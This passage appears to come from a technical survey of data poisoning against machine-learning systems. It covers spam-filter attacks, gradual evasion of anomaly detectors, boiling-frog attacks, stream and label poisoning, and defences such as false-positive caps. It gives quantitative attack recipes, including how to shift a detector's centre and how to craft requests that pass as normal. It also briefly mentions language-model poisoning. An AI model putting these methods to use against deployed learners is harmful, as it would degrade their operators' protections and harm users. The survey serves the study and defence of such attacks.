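The survey suggests that in a causative integrity attack, a spammer could turn "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words are present cannot distinguish the two. If it trains on the second text as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to accept the first.

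Later authors call causative attacks data poisoning, and exploratory attacks include evasion. An availability attack in this taxonomy can target a single email, whereas Vassilev and colleagues later use "availability poisoning" for attacks that degrade a model's performance in general.

How much of the training data does a causative attacker need to control? Barreno and colleagues cite a theoretical answer that Kearns and Li published in 1993. Suppose the learner aims for an error rate of at most ε, and an attacker can replace a share β of the training examples with anything, including false labels. In general, the attacker can prevent the learner from reliably reaching its aim if:

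β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 1%, this is just under 1% of the training data. The result describes the worst case, and real attackers usually have less freedom. The SpamBayes experiments tested what a more limited attacker could do to a filter in actual use.

### The SpamBayes experiments

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for instance every week, on all the mail its users receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the headers. Every attack email enters the training set correctly labelled as spam, so the attacks are clean-label. Training only on the filter's mistakes would not necessarily keep these emails out, because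 the attacker may be able to write emails that the current filter gets wrong.

SpamBayes gives each word a spam score between 0 and 1:

score(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. The score compares the share of spam that contains the word with the share of legitimate mail that does, and it is 0.5 when the shares are equal.

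Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and a word occurs in 100 of the legitimate emails and in none of the spam. Its score is 0. The attacker then sends 100 spam emails that contain it, which brings the spam total to 5,100:

score = (5,000 × 100) / (5,000 × 100 + 5,100 × 100) = 0.495

Before the attack, the word was strong evidence that an email was legitimate. Now it counts for nothing, because SpamBayes ignores words with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. (The example leaves out a correction that pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value.)

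The same attack raises the scores of rarer words more. If the word had occurred in only 10 legitimate emails, its score would have risen to 0.91, making it evidence of spam, while a word in 1,000 legitimate emails would have reached only 0.09. More clean data also weakens the attack. With twice as much mail of both kinds, and the original word in 200 legitimate emails, 100 attack emails would raise its score to just 0.33. SpamBayes differs in this way from the language models in the 250-document study, where extra clean data made little difference.

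One email can contain thousands of words, so the attacker can change thousands of word scores at once. SpamBayes scores a message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, using those furthest from 0.5. By default, it labels a message legitimate if its score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues considered an "unsure" label on legitimate mail nearly as harmful as a spam label, because users must then search another folder or sort through a cluttered inbox.

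#### Blocking ordinary mail

In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam full of ordinary words so that users lose legitimate mail, switch the filter off and then see the spammer's advertisements. The researchers trained SpamBayes on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 messages built around the correspondence of the energy company Enron. They added attack emails amounting to 0.1% to 10% of the training set, and repeated each test ten times with different messages held back for testing.

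Researchers tried three word lists in the attack emails: an English dictionary of 98,568 words, the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of online newsgroup posts, and a simulated list of every possible word. With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training messages, the newsgroup list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. It did more damage than the dictionary because it also contained slang and common misspellings.

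In the 2010 survey, Barreno and colleagues give a fuller breakdown for smaller training sets of about 1,000 emails, where 1% is only about ten attack emails. The verdicts on legitimate mail were:

| Attack | Legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Newsgroup words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

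The filter's detection of spam actually improved, from 80% to at least 98%, because it had become suspicious of nearly everything.

A poisoning rate of 1% understates the size of these attacks, because the attack emails were very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% of the messages, the newsgroup attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. At 1%, it would have contained about three times as many. A limit on the length of training emails might therefore have exposed or weakened the attack, although the researchers thought that attackers could adapt to such checks.

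#### Blocking one expected message

In a focused attack, the attacker tries to stop a single email from arriving. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably include, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees. When the filter trains on this spam, the spam scores of those words rise.

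The researchers used an inbox of 5,000 emails, half of them spam, and picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets. To simulate partial knowledge, they gave the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each word of the target correctly. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 emails as 16% of the training mail, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.) With 100 attack emails and half of the words guessed, it succeeded against 32% of the targets.

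Partial guesses can work because the scores of correctly guessed words rise sharply. The scores of the other words fall slightly, since the attack adds spam emails that do not contain them, but this usually offsets little of the increase.

The attack did much better in the smaller inboxes of the 2010 experiments, where about ten attack emails with half of the target's words were enough to get 23% of the targets marked as spam and 71% as unsure. When the attacker knew 90% of the words, none of the 35 targets was classified as legitimate. This may be because a smaller inbox contains fewer earlier uses of the target's words, so the attack emails have less evidence to outweigh.

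A focused attack is also harder to notice than a dictionary attack, because most other mail still arrives. When Barreno and colleagues measured each email's effect on the filter's accuracy before training on it, they caught every dictionary email but missed at least three-quarters of the focused ones, because those target a message that has not yet arrived.

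## How far can a patient attacker shift a detector that retrains on its own traffic?

The SpamBayes attacks did their damage in a single retraining. An attacker with more time can shift a detector a little at each update, using each shift to make the next one possible. The total possible shift is easiest to calculate for an anomaly detector, which learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm at anything too different. Network operators use such detectors because many attacks are new and nobody can label every request by hand. If the detector retrains on the traffic it has accepted, an attacker only needs inputs that the current version classifies as normal, without any false labels.

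### A detector with a moving centre

The simplest detector of this kind turns each request into a point in space, for instance by counting the short byte sequences in it. It accepts a new point if the point lies within a fixed radius r of the centre, which is the mean of its past points. With streaming updates, it adds only accepted points to its data and recomputes the mean after each one.

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept an exploit (a request that lets them take over a server) that lies a distance D outside this sphere. Sending the exploit now would raise an alarm, so the attacker first sends a harmless request that lies exactly on the sphere's edge, in the direction of the exploit. Of all the points the detector would accept, this one moves the mean, and so the sphere's centre, furthest in that direction. The next request can then lie slightly further out. Once the centre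 has moved by D, the detector accepts the exploit.

The number of requests this takes depends on what the detector does with its old data. Suppose it starts with n honest points and keeps everything. The k-th attack point is then one of n + k points and lies r away from the current centre, so it moves the mean by r/(n + k). After m attack points, the total shift is:

D = r × (1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+m)) ≈ r ln(1 + m/n)

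Solving for m gives the number of points the attacker needs:

m ≈ n (e^(D/r) − 1)

The attacker's effort grows exponentially because every attack point stays in the data and makes the mean harder to move. Barreno and colleagues gave the same expression in 2006 as a lower bound on that effort.

Now suppose the detector always keeps n points, and each new point replaces an average old one, meaning one that lies at the current centre. Every attack point then moves the mean by r/n, however many came before it, and the attacker needs:

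m = nD/r

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove both results. For a detector that starts with 100 points, they give approximately:

| Shift needed | Attack points if the detector keeps everything | Attack points if each replaces an average old point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2r | 22 | 20 |
| r | 170 | 100 |
| 3r | 1,900 | 300 |
| 5r | 14,700 | 500 |

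Keeping all past data looks much safer against large shifts, but it makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes in traffic. After a million requests, a new one has a weight of one millionth, whether it comes from an attacker or from a customer using a new browser. Kloft and Laskov consider the exponential result of little practical use because a detector that never discards old data loses most of the benefit of online training. Discarding old data lets the detector adapt faster but also lets an attacker shift it faster, and a larger n slows both.

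Which old point the detector drops also matters. An ordinary sliding window drops the oldest point, and in the example with n = 100 and D = 3r, this lets the exploit through after about 170 attack points instead of 300. The oldest points lie furthest behind the moving centre, so removing one moves the mean further than removing an average point would.

Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point most similar to the new one, which should keep the data varied. In simulations with 100 starting points, the attacker still moved the centre in proportion to the number of points sent. With two measurements per point, the centre moved about as slowly as in a detector that keeps everything. With 100 measurements, it moved faster than when each new point replaced an average one. Points with many measurements tend to lie far apart, so even the nearest stored point can be far from its replacement.

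### Why patience pays

With periodic retraining, the attacker can send many points between updates, but they must all lie inside the sphere from the last update. If the detector keeps its old data, one retraining therefore moves the centre by less than r, no matter how many points arrive. Barreno and colleagues describe a trade-off in which points sent early move the centre sooner but also add weight that later points must shift. The attacker needs the fewest points when the total amount of data grows by the same factor before each retraining.

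Their calculation for a fixed number of retrainings starts without any honest data. Adding n honest points at the start gives, for T retrainings:

m = n × ((T / (T − D/r))^T − 1)

With n = 100 and D = 3r, an attacker who has four retrainings needs 25,500 points. An attacker with 12 retrainings needs about 3,060, and one with 52 needs about 2,100, close to the 1,900 needed with streaming updates. If the detector retrains weekly, spreading the attack over a year instead of a month cuts the number of points by more than 90%.

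### What honest traffic does

So far we have assumed that every new point comes from the attacker. On a working server, most requests come from ordinary users, and those requests pull the centre back.

Let v be the attacker's share of the new points, and suppose that honest points average out at the original centre and that the detector accepts them all. When the centre has moved a distance d, an attack point on the edge pulls it r/n further, while an honest point pulls it back by d/n on average. The expected movement per new point is:

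(v·r − (1 − v)·d) / n

This is zero when:

d = r · v / (1 − v)

An attacker who sends 10% of the points can therefore move the centre by about 0.11r on average, and one who sends 20% can move it by 0.25r. Moving it by 3r takes 75% of the points. Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected shift approaches the limit set by the attacker's share and never exceeds it, so an attacker who sends less than the required share generally fails, even with unlimited time. In a simulation with v = 5%, a window of 100,000 points and 500,000 updates, the centre closely followed the predicted path towards 0.053r.

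The amount of data the detector keeps affects only how quickly the centre approaches the limit. A detector that keeps everything approaches the same limit more slowly.

But the limit is an average. In a small window, a chance run of attack points can carry the centre past it for a while, and the attacker needs the exploit to get through only once. Kloft and Laskov show that this variation disappears as the window grows. They also assume that honest traffic does not drift. If it does, the centre follows it, and the attacker's limit is measured from the new honest mean.

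### How the brake fails

As the sphere moves towards the exploit, legitimate points on the opposite side start to fall outside it. The detector raises false alarms on these points and stops learning from them, even though they would have pulled the centre back the most.

A one-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Suppose honest points are spread evenly from −r to r around the original centre. When the centre has moved by d, the detector rejects a share d/(2r) of them, and the ones it still accepts average d/2 instead of 0. An honest point now pulls the centre back by an average of:

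(1 − d/(2r)) × (d/2) / n

This pull is strongest at d = r, where it equals r/(4n), and it weakens beyond that. An attacker with 10% of the points can now move the centre by about 0.25r instead of 0.11r. One with more than 20% can move it as far as they like, because the honest pull is never strong enough to stop it. Eventually the detector rejects all honest traffic. (Real traffic usually clusters nearer the centre than in this example, so fewer points fall outside at first.)

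An attack like this is easy to notice if anyone counts the false alarms. With the centre at 0.25r, the detector in the example rejects about 13% of honest points. Kloft and Laskov propose a cap on the false positive rate, written α. If the detector rejects more than this share of honest points, the operator restores a safe earlier version. Provided that honest data are symmetric along the line towards the exploit, the expected shift is then at most:

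r · (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

With v = 10% and a cap of 0.5%, this is 0.117r, only slightly more than the 0.111r for a detector that accepts all honest points. The operator has to estimate the false positive rate before training on the new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding the data back for about a day to do this, which makes the detector about a day slower to follow real changes.

### Tests on web traffic

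To check the bounds, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at a German research institute and randomly drew 2,950 of them as honest data. For the attacks, they used 69 examples of 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. Their detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained, with its radius set to reject 0.1% of honest requests.

An attacker has to turn each point in space into a request that the server will process without an error. Kloft and Laskov built these requests by joining pieces of ordinary ones in the right proportions. They suggest hiding the joined pieces in a part of the request that servers ignore, such as the body of a request to fetch a page. The resulting requests are long, which makes them conspicuous.

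They began with an attacker who controls all new traffic and a detector that holds 250 points, dropping the nearest one each time a new point arrives. The exploits got through after the attacker had sent roughly 5 to 90 requests, equal to between 2% and 35% of the number of points the detector held. The detector's centre moved about half as fast as the theory predicts for a detector that replaces average points. The researchers attribute the slower movement to the approximations needed to build real requests.

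They then calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would need if honest requests kept arriving. The answers ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. For the exploits nearest to and furthest from normal traffic, they also simulated the attack with shares just below and just above the predicted one, against a detector that replaces average points:

| Exploit | Distance outside the sphere | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
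|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058r | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179r | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions were accurate, but the distances are worrying. Every exploit lay within 0.18r of the edge, and over such short distances keeping old data hardly helps. If an attacker controls all new traffic and the detector starts with 1,000 points, a shift of 0.179r takes about 196 attack points when the detector keeps everything and 179 when it replaces average points.

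Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying 5% or more of the traffic could be prohibitively difficult on a highly visible site, but it may be easy on a small one. By the formula above, the attacker needs D/r attack requests for every legitimate one. The institute's server received about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would have needed to add between 840 and 2,600 a day, which a single computer can easily send. An operator could notice that many requests from one source, and limits per source are among the defences discussed later.

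The tests favoured the attacker by letting it know the detector's exact state throughout. Kloft and Laskov consider this realistic, because someone who can observe the same traffic can estimate the centre. The tests also helped the detector, because the simulated honest traffic was drawn repeatedly from a fixed set of 500 requests and so had no concept drift. Drift in real traffic could itself cause false alarms, making it harder to set a cap that catches attacks without constantly interrupting the updates.

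### Boiling the frog

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Intel studied gradual poisoning of a more complex detector, which monitors traffic volumes in a large network. They tested several ways of poisoning it and developed a defence.

The detector records the number of bytes crossing each link at regular intervals, such as every five minutes. Volumes on different links rise and fall together because one flow of data crosses several links and because most people are online at the same times of day. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few combinations of links that account for most of this variation. The detector treats variation along these combinations as normal and raises an alarm when the part of a measurement that they do not explain is large. A sudden flood of traffic from one point of the network to another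 usually makes this part large.

The attacker plans a flood of this kind, a denial-of-service attack meant to overwhelm its target. Beforehand, they send varying amounts of extra traffic along the same route. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most, so the added variation turns one of the detector's normal directions towards the attacker's route. When the flood comes, the detector treats much of it as ordinary variation. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) classes this as an integrity attack.

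If the detector retrains periodically, the attacker can add very little traffic at first and more before each retraining. This is called the boiling frog attack, after the story that a frog will stay in water that heats slowly enough. Each new version of the detector has learned from the previous period's extra traffic, so it tolerates slightly more in the next. An attacker who started with 1% of a link's normal volume and increased the extra traffic by 10% each week would reach 10% of normal volume in about 24 weeks, without a sudden jump.

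*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, by the same group, compares this gradual attack with poisoning the detector in a single training period. The gradual attack needed far less extra traffic and only moderately more time. This agrees with the calculation for the moving centre, where spreading the attack over more retrainings also reduced the attack data needed. But the attack on the moving centre shifts the detector's average, while the attack on PCA changes which kinds of variation are classified as normal, so checking only whether average traffic has shifted could miss the PCA attack.

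### From simple detectors to modern classifiers

These results concern models simple enough to analyse exactly. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that earlier studies of poisoning had covered only simple anomaly detectors, and it extends such attacks to a common type of classifier.

Classifiers that train on their own predictions have the same feedback between accepting data and learning from it as sphere-based detectors, and Carlini exploited it with the dog-to-cat series. The trade-off over memory should also apply widely, because any method that gives recent data more weight also gives recent poison more weight.

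The formulas, however, depend on a fixed radius and on one point among n moving the mean by no more than r/n. Modern classifiers generally lack both properties. Neural networks have no such simple limit, and a few examples can create a behaviour that ordinary data neither trigger nor correct. This may be why the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share in the language model experiments, whereas the share determines how far the centre of a simple detector can move. The formula r·v/(1 − v) therefore can't convert a 10% poisoning rate into a safe limit for a neural network.

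A neural network also has no single centre that the attacker can use to work out which point to send next. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studies poisoning of autoencoders that retrain online to detect attacks on industrial control systems. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data, and the detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. The attacker has to search for inputs that the current network reconstructs well enough to avoid an alarm, and that make it reconstruct the planned attack better after the next update.

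Classifiers trained on labelled examples are harder to shift, because the attacker's input must also receive a label that helps the attack. For models trained by gradient steps, the best poisoned example depends on the current weights, so an attacker who can observe the model during training may be able to choose better examples.

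## How much does it help an attacker to act while the model is learning?

An attacker who acts during training can choose when each poisoned example arrives and tailor it to the model's current state. Good timing can greatly increase the damage that a given number of examples does. The benefit of watching the model is harder to measure, because most experiments that allow it also let the attacker alter much or all of the data.

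### Why order matters in a stream

In offline training, the order of the examples doesn't affect the total loss over a dataset, so it doesn't affect the weights that minimise that loss. Developers usually approach those weights in small steps, but they shuffle the data first, so an attacker can't choose which examples come last.

With streaming updates, each example changes the model once, and later examples then modify the result. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, illustrate this with a model that estimates an average. In its simplest form, it updates its estimate θ after each data point z:

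θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + ηzₜ

With a learning rate η of 0.01, the newest point has a weight of 1% and a point from 100 steps earlier has a weight of 0.37%. If an attacker sends 100 identical points in a row, the estimate moves 63% of the way to the attacker's value. In an ordinary average of 10,000 points, the same 100 points would move the estimate 1% of the way, wherever they came in the sequence.

The model is exposed here because it gives old data less and less weight. If the learning rate at step t is 1/t, the same rule computes the ordinary average of all the points so far, and their order has no effect. But that model also adapts slowly, like the moving-centre detector that kept all its data.

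### Attacks planned with the whole stream in view

Wang and Chaudhuri measured what an attacker can gain from order. Their attacker may alter at most K examples in a stream of T, and wants to raise the classifier's error rate, f(w). The goal is to harm the final model in the semi-online setting and every version of it in the fully online one:

- Semi-online: maximise f(w_T)
- Fully online: maximise f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T)

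In both cases the weights must follow the standard update rule, and every feature must stay between −1 and 1. Without the limit on features, a single example with enormous values could move the weights as far as the attacker liked.

To improve an altered example, the attacker calculates how a small change to it would affect the next set of weights, how those would affect the following set, and so on to the end. The error rate changes in jumps, which makes this calculation impossible, so the researchers used a smooth substitute: the attack pushes the model to fit a separate set of examples whose labels they had reversed. There are far too many ways to choose K positions to try them all, so they tested three strategies:

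- The incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example would help most.
- The interval attack alters K consecutive examples and tries different starting points.
- The teach-and-reinforce attack alters a block of examples at the start to teach the model the wrong rule, then alters others at regular intervals so that the model keeps it.

They attacked logistic regression models on streams of 400 examples. The four datasets were artificial two-dimensional clusters, handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam and legitimate emails. Each model started from weights trained offline on clean data and was over 90% accurate if nobody altered the stream. For comparison, one attacker flipped K labels, and another used a method designed for offline training and put its K poisoned examples at random positions in the stream.

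The stream attacks were highly effective on the digits, clothing and emails, where they beat both comparisons, but not on the artificial clusters. Overall, the incremental and interval attacks did the most harm to the final model, while teach-and-reinforce did the most harm throughout the stream. For teach-and-reinforce, the best plan on the clusters and emails was usually to put three-quarters of the alterations in the opening block. On the digits and clothing, spreading most or all of them along the stream often worked better.

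The positions that the incremental and interval attacks chose depended on how quickly the learning rate fell:

| Learning rate | Rate at the 400th example, compared with the first | Where attacks on the final model struck | Where attacks on all the models struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same | End | Start, or spread out |
| Slow decay | 1/20 | End | Start, or spread out |
| Fast decay | 1/400 | Start | Start |

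An attacker who cares only about the final model does best to attack late if the learning rate is constant or falls slowly, because few honest examples remain to correct the damage. If the rate falls quickly, late examples hardly change the model, so the attacker has to act early. The attacks worked best when the rate fell quickly, and the final model was easier to harm than the whole series of models. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that in both cases the classifier depends heavily on a small number of examples.

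Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the whole stream in advance, so it is in effect a static attacker. Their experiment shows the value of knowing the stream's order and using a method suited to it, not the value of watching the model. Bose and colleagues nevertheless cite the work as evidence that attackers who react to the model can be stronger than static ones.

### Poisoning as a control problem

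Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who doesn't know what data will come next. They treat poisoning as a control problem, in which the attacker steers the model one step at a time:

- The state is the current model and the honest example that has just arrived.
- The action is the altered example that the attacker passes on in its place.
- The cost of a step is λ × (distance of the model from the attacker's target) + (size of the alteration), where λ sets how much the attacker cares about the target.

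The attacker tries to minimise the total cost over time, with each later step counting 1% less than the one before.

The attacker cannot see future examples but can use past ones to estimate roughly what to expect. At every step, the attacker uses the data seen so far to simulate a plausible sequence of future examples, works out the best alterations for perhaps the next 100 steps, and carries out only the first. The attacker then observes the new model and the next example, and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control and use it in cars and chemical plants. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error before the attack starts. With this method, the attacker does not need to know the model's update rule.

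Their first test was a clustering task, not classification. The honest data formed two clusters around −1 and +1. The model began with its cluster centres at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them outwards to −3 and +3. The total costs over 500 steps, where lower is better for the attacker, were:

| Attack | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy: minimises the immediate cost | 3,372 |
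| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Planning 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Planning with the whole stream known | 1,256 |

An attacker that planned without knowing the future achieved 99.6% of the reduction possible with full knowledge. It made large alterations early to move the centres quickly, then small ones to hold them in place. The greedy attacker never made the large early alterations, and it barely moved the model.

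The pattern held in ten tasks with real data, half of which used logistic regression classifiers. In seven tasks, the researchers tested an attacker that planned 80 steps ahead, and it did as well as one with full knowledge every time. In the other three, they only had enough computing time to plan 20 steps ahead, and reinforcement learning did better than planning.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what ignorance can cost the attacker. If ε measures the difference between the true distribution of the data and the attacker's estimate, G is the highest possible cost of one step, and γ is the discount per step, the extra cost is at most:

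γGε / (1 − γ)²

For data drawn from a finite set, their bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples seen, so four times as much data halves it. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives 9,900Gε, but the total cost cannot exceed 100G, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. The experiments are therefore better evidence.

The test conditions also favor the attacker. Honest examples always come from the same distribution, so past examples are a good guide to future ones. Concept drift would probably make planning harder. The attacker also intercepts every example and may alter all of them, limited only by a penalty for making changes. The researchers did not test an attacker with the same limited knowledge who had to choose every alteration in advance. The results therefore show that knowing future examples adds little, but not how much the attacker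 gains from observing as training proceeds.

### A sudden drop after quiet preparation

Some operators watch a model's accuracy and stop training if it declines. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that keeps accuracy roughly steady until a single update ruins the model.

When a model takes a step on one batch of examples, its loss on other data changes by approximately:

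change in loss ≈ −β (g_test · g_batch)

Here β is the learning rate, and the two gradients give the directions in which the loss rises on held-out data and on the batch. They usually point in similar directions, so the product is positive and learning from the batch also reduces the loss on held-out data. The attacker first alters a series of batches to move the weights to a point where the gradients conflict for one particular batch, so that training on it makes the model worse. Each altered batch must produce nearly the same update as the unaltered batch would have, which keeps accuracy up in the meantime. The final batch can be unaltered because the earlier ones have already moved the weights to that point.

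The largest drop came from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a central server. The model sorted small photographs into ten classes. Without preparation, one poisoned update cut its accuracy from 83% to 72%. After 1,000 preparatory steps, its accuracy was still 82%, but a single update on an unaltered batch cut it to 28%. This attacker altered the updates themselves, however, which gives an attacker much more control than altering photographs.

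Attackers who could only make small changes to the images did less damage:

| Final batch | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, no preparation | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| Altered, no preparation | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Unaltered, after preparation | 80.9% | 76.9% |
| Altered, after preparation | 81.2% | 70.1% |

The altered batches in the table use the largest changes tested. The researchers increased the last drop from 11 to 12 points by also raising the training algorithm's momentum during the preparation, but an attacker who controls only data could not change that setting.

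Pang and colleagues note that the preparation in the federated example took up two of 42 passes through the data, so an attacker who poisoned everything in those two passes would have poisoned only 4.76% of the data overall, but 100% of the data in those passes. In a separate test with altered images, reducing the poisoned share of each batch from 100% to 10% cut the final drop from 12.0 to 6.2 points. In the comparison with an unprepared attack, the prepared attacker poisons many batches and the unprepared attacker poisons one, so some of the extra damage comes from having more poison.

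An operator who notices the drop can restore the previous version of the model, but that version is still sensitive to the same batch.

### Attacks that change only the labels

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, analysed a model, the student, that learns from labels supplied by another model, the teacher. The attacker leaves the inputs alone and shifts each label y towards a target label y*:

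altered label = (1 − a)y + a·y*

The labels are numbers, so the attacker can change them by degrees. An a of 0 leaves the label alone, and an a of 1 replaces it with the target. Larger alterations cost more, and a parameter C sets the price. For a linear student trained in very large batches, the attacker's best long-run choice is:

a = d = 1 / (C + 1)

where d is how far the student ends up along the line from the teacher (0) to the target (1).

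Suppose the target is always the opposite of the right answer, so y* = −y. The altered label is then (1 − 2a)y. As long as a is below one half, the label is weaker than it should be but has the correct sign, so the student still classifies everything correctly. Once a passes one half, the sign flips and the student gets everything wrong. This happens at C = 1:

| Price C | Alteration a | Altered label when y = 1 | Student's accuracy |
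|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | −0.05 | 0% |

An operator who checked only accuracy would see no problem until the attack was strong enough to succeed. Margiotta and colleagues found similar collapses with real images. They tested logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, and two larger networks on images of cats and dogs. In the larger networks, only the last layer was still learning. In the linear model, accuracy fell more gradually when batches were small, because the student's weights fluctuated.

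Small batches also help the attacker. For C = 1, an attack that looks only one step ahead moves the student 75% of the way to the target when examples arrive one at a time, 55% in batches of ten, and 50% in very large batches. An attacker who must apply the same *a* to a whole batch can't adjust it for each example, but an attacker who can set *a* separately for every label does as well with large batches as with single examples.

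The analysis also shows what happens when the attacker reaches only a share ρ of the labels. In large batches, the student then moves by:

d ≈ 1 / (C/ρ + 1)

With 10% of the labels, C has to fall to 0.1 before accuracy collapses. At that point a is 5, so each altered label overshoots its target by a wide margin to outweigh nine honest ones. If labels cannot go past the target, as when users can only choose between "spam" and "not spam", an attacker needs more than half of them to reverse the classifier in this model. (Attacks on a few chosen inputs can need far less, as the backdoor experiments showed.)

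Margiotta and colleagues come closest to a fair test of adaptivity. They compared an attacker who applies the same a at every step, one who sees the current model and the next example, and one who knows the whole future. All three could alter every label, with the same penalty for alterations. When the model learned from one example at a time, the constant attacker did worst, with the highest combined penalty for alterations and missed targets. The attacker who reacted to the model did almost as well as the one who knew the future.

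The formulas imply that for C = 1 and a slow learning rate, reacting during training cuts the attacker's cost roughly in half when examples arrive singly, by only about 9% when they arrive in batches of ten, and not at all when the batches are very large. Most of this gain seems to come from seeing each example rather than from tracking the model's weights, because a model that has settled near its final weights hardly changes from one step to the next. The attacker lowers its cost by making the largest alterations to examples where the right label and the target differ most.

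Margiotta and colleagues tuned this one-step attack to give extra weight to the harm at the next step, which is why it did well while Zhang and colleagues' greedy attack failed. In their main simulations with the linear model, they multiplied that harm by about 50 to stand in for the harm at all later steps.

### Is online training weaker in itself?

None of these experiments compares an adaptive attacker with a static one that has the same number of poisoned examples, the same freedom to alter them and the same goal. The averaging model is simple enough that we can calculate this comparison. Suppose the attacker supplies a share v of the points, each at most a distance r from the true average. The poison then shifts the estimate by at most v·r in an offline dataset, and by at most v·r on average in a long stream with a constant learning rate, whatever the attacker observes.

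In this example, the online learner is more vulnerable only because the attacker can concentrate the poisoned points. An attacker who controls 1% of the points and spreads them evenly moves the estimate by about 0.01r, but one who sends 100 of them in a single burst temporarily moves it by 0.63r. A low poisoning rate over a whole year therefore offers little protection if the attacker can supply most of the points in one afternoon.

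Periodic retraining only on new data has the same weakness. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) considers models that learn a sequence of tasks and an attacker who can access the data for only one of them. It points out that most standard defences assume only a small share of the training data is poisoned. But an attacker who poisons one task out of 20 may control all the data used in one update, even if that is only 5% of the total.

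In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) studied an attacker who knows the model's current state and poisons some of the tasks it learns in sequence. They considered training methods that limit how far each task can move the model from its previous weights. If the attacker poisons a constant share of the tasks and shifts the data in a chosen direction, no such method can guarantee that the model converges to the right answer in every case, because the poison may look just like a real change in the data. If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however severely, a check that compares successive updates can restore the guarantee.

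Such an attack may still fail even when there is no guarantee against it. Offline training has a similar limit, since Kearns and Li showed that reliable learning is also impossible there when the attacker controls a large enough constant share of the data.

Some theory suggests that seeing the data gives an attacker only a limited advantage. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare attackers who see a sample before corrupting it with attackers who don't. Any method that withstands attackers who don't see the sample can also withstand those who do, if it is given a larger sample and uses a random part of it. The sample may have to be much larger, though, and the proof applies to a sample drawn once, so it does not cover an attacker who watches a model learn.

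Most real attackers also see less than those in the experiments, who usually know the model's exact weights. A spammer normally sees only whether test messages land in the inbox or the spam folder. Bose and colleagues assume the attacker can see the whole model when they calculate guaranteed limits on the damage because, like Wang and Chaudhuri, they do not want to rely on secrecy. An attacker may not need to know the weights, though. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an attack on recommender systems that used reinforcement learning to improve its poisoned data from the systems' feedback alone.

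### How later clean data can wash poison out

If a model gives old data less weight over time, the effect of old poisoned data also fades. In the averaging model, each clean point multiplies the remaining shift by 1 − η. With a learning rate of 0.01, half of the shift is gone after 69 clean points and 99% after about 460. In a frozen model, the full shift would remain until somebody retrained the model.

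This explains why the attackers who wanted lasting harm kept altering examples. Teach-and-reinforce uses some of its alterations to maintain the harm it has already done, and the planning attacker in the clustering task continued after the centres had reached their targets. If the learning rate were raised to 0.1, seven clean points would be enough to halve the damage, but each poisoned point would also do ten times as much harm when it arrived. A learning rate that decays quickly is the worst case, because the model learns a great deal from early poison and very little from the clean data that could correct it.

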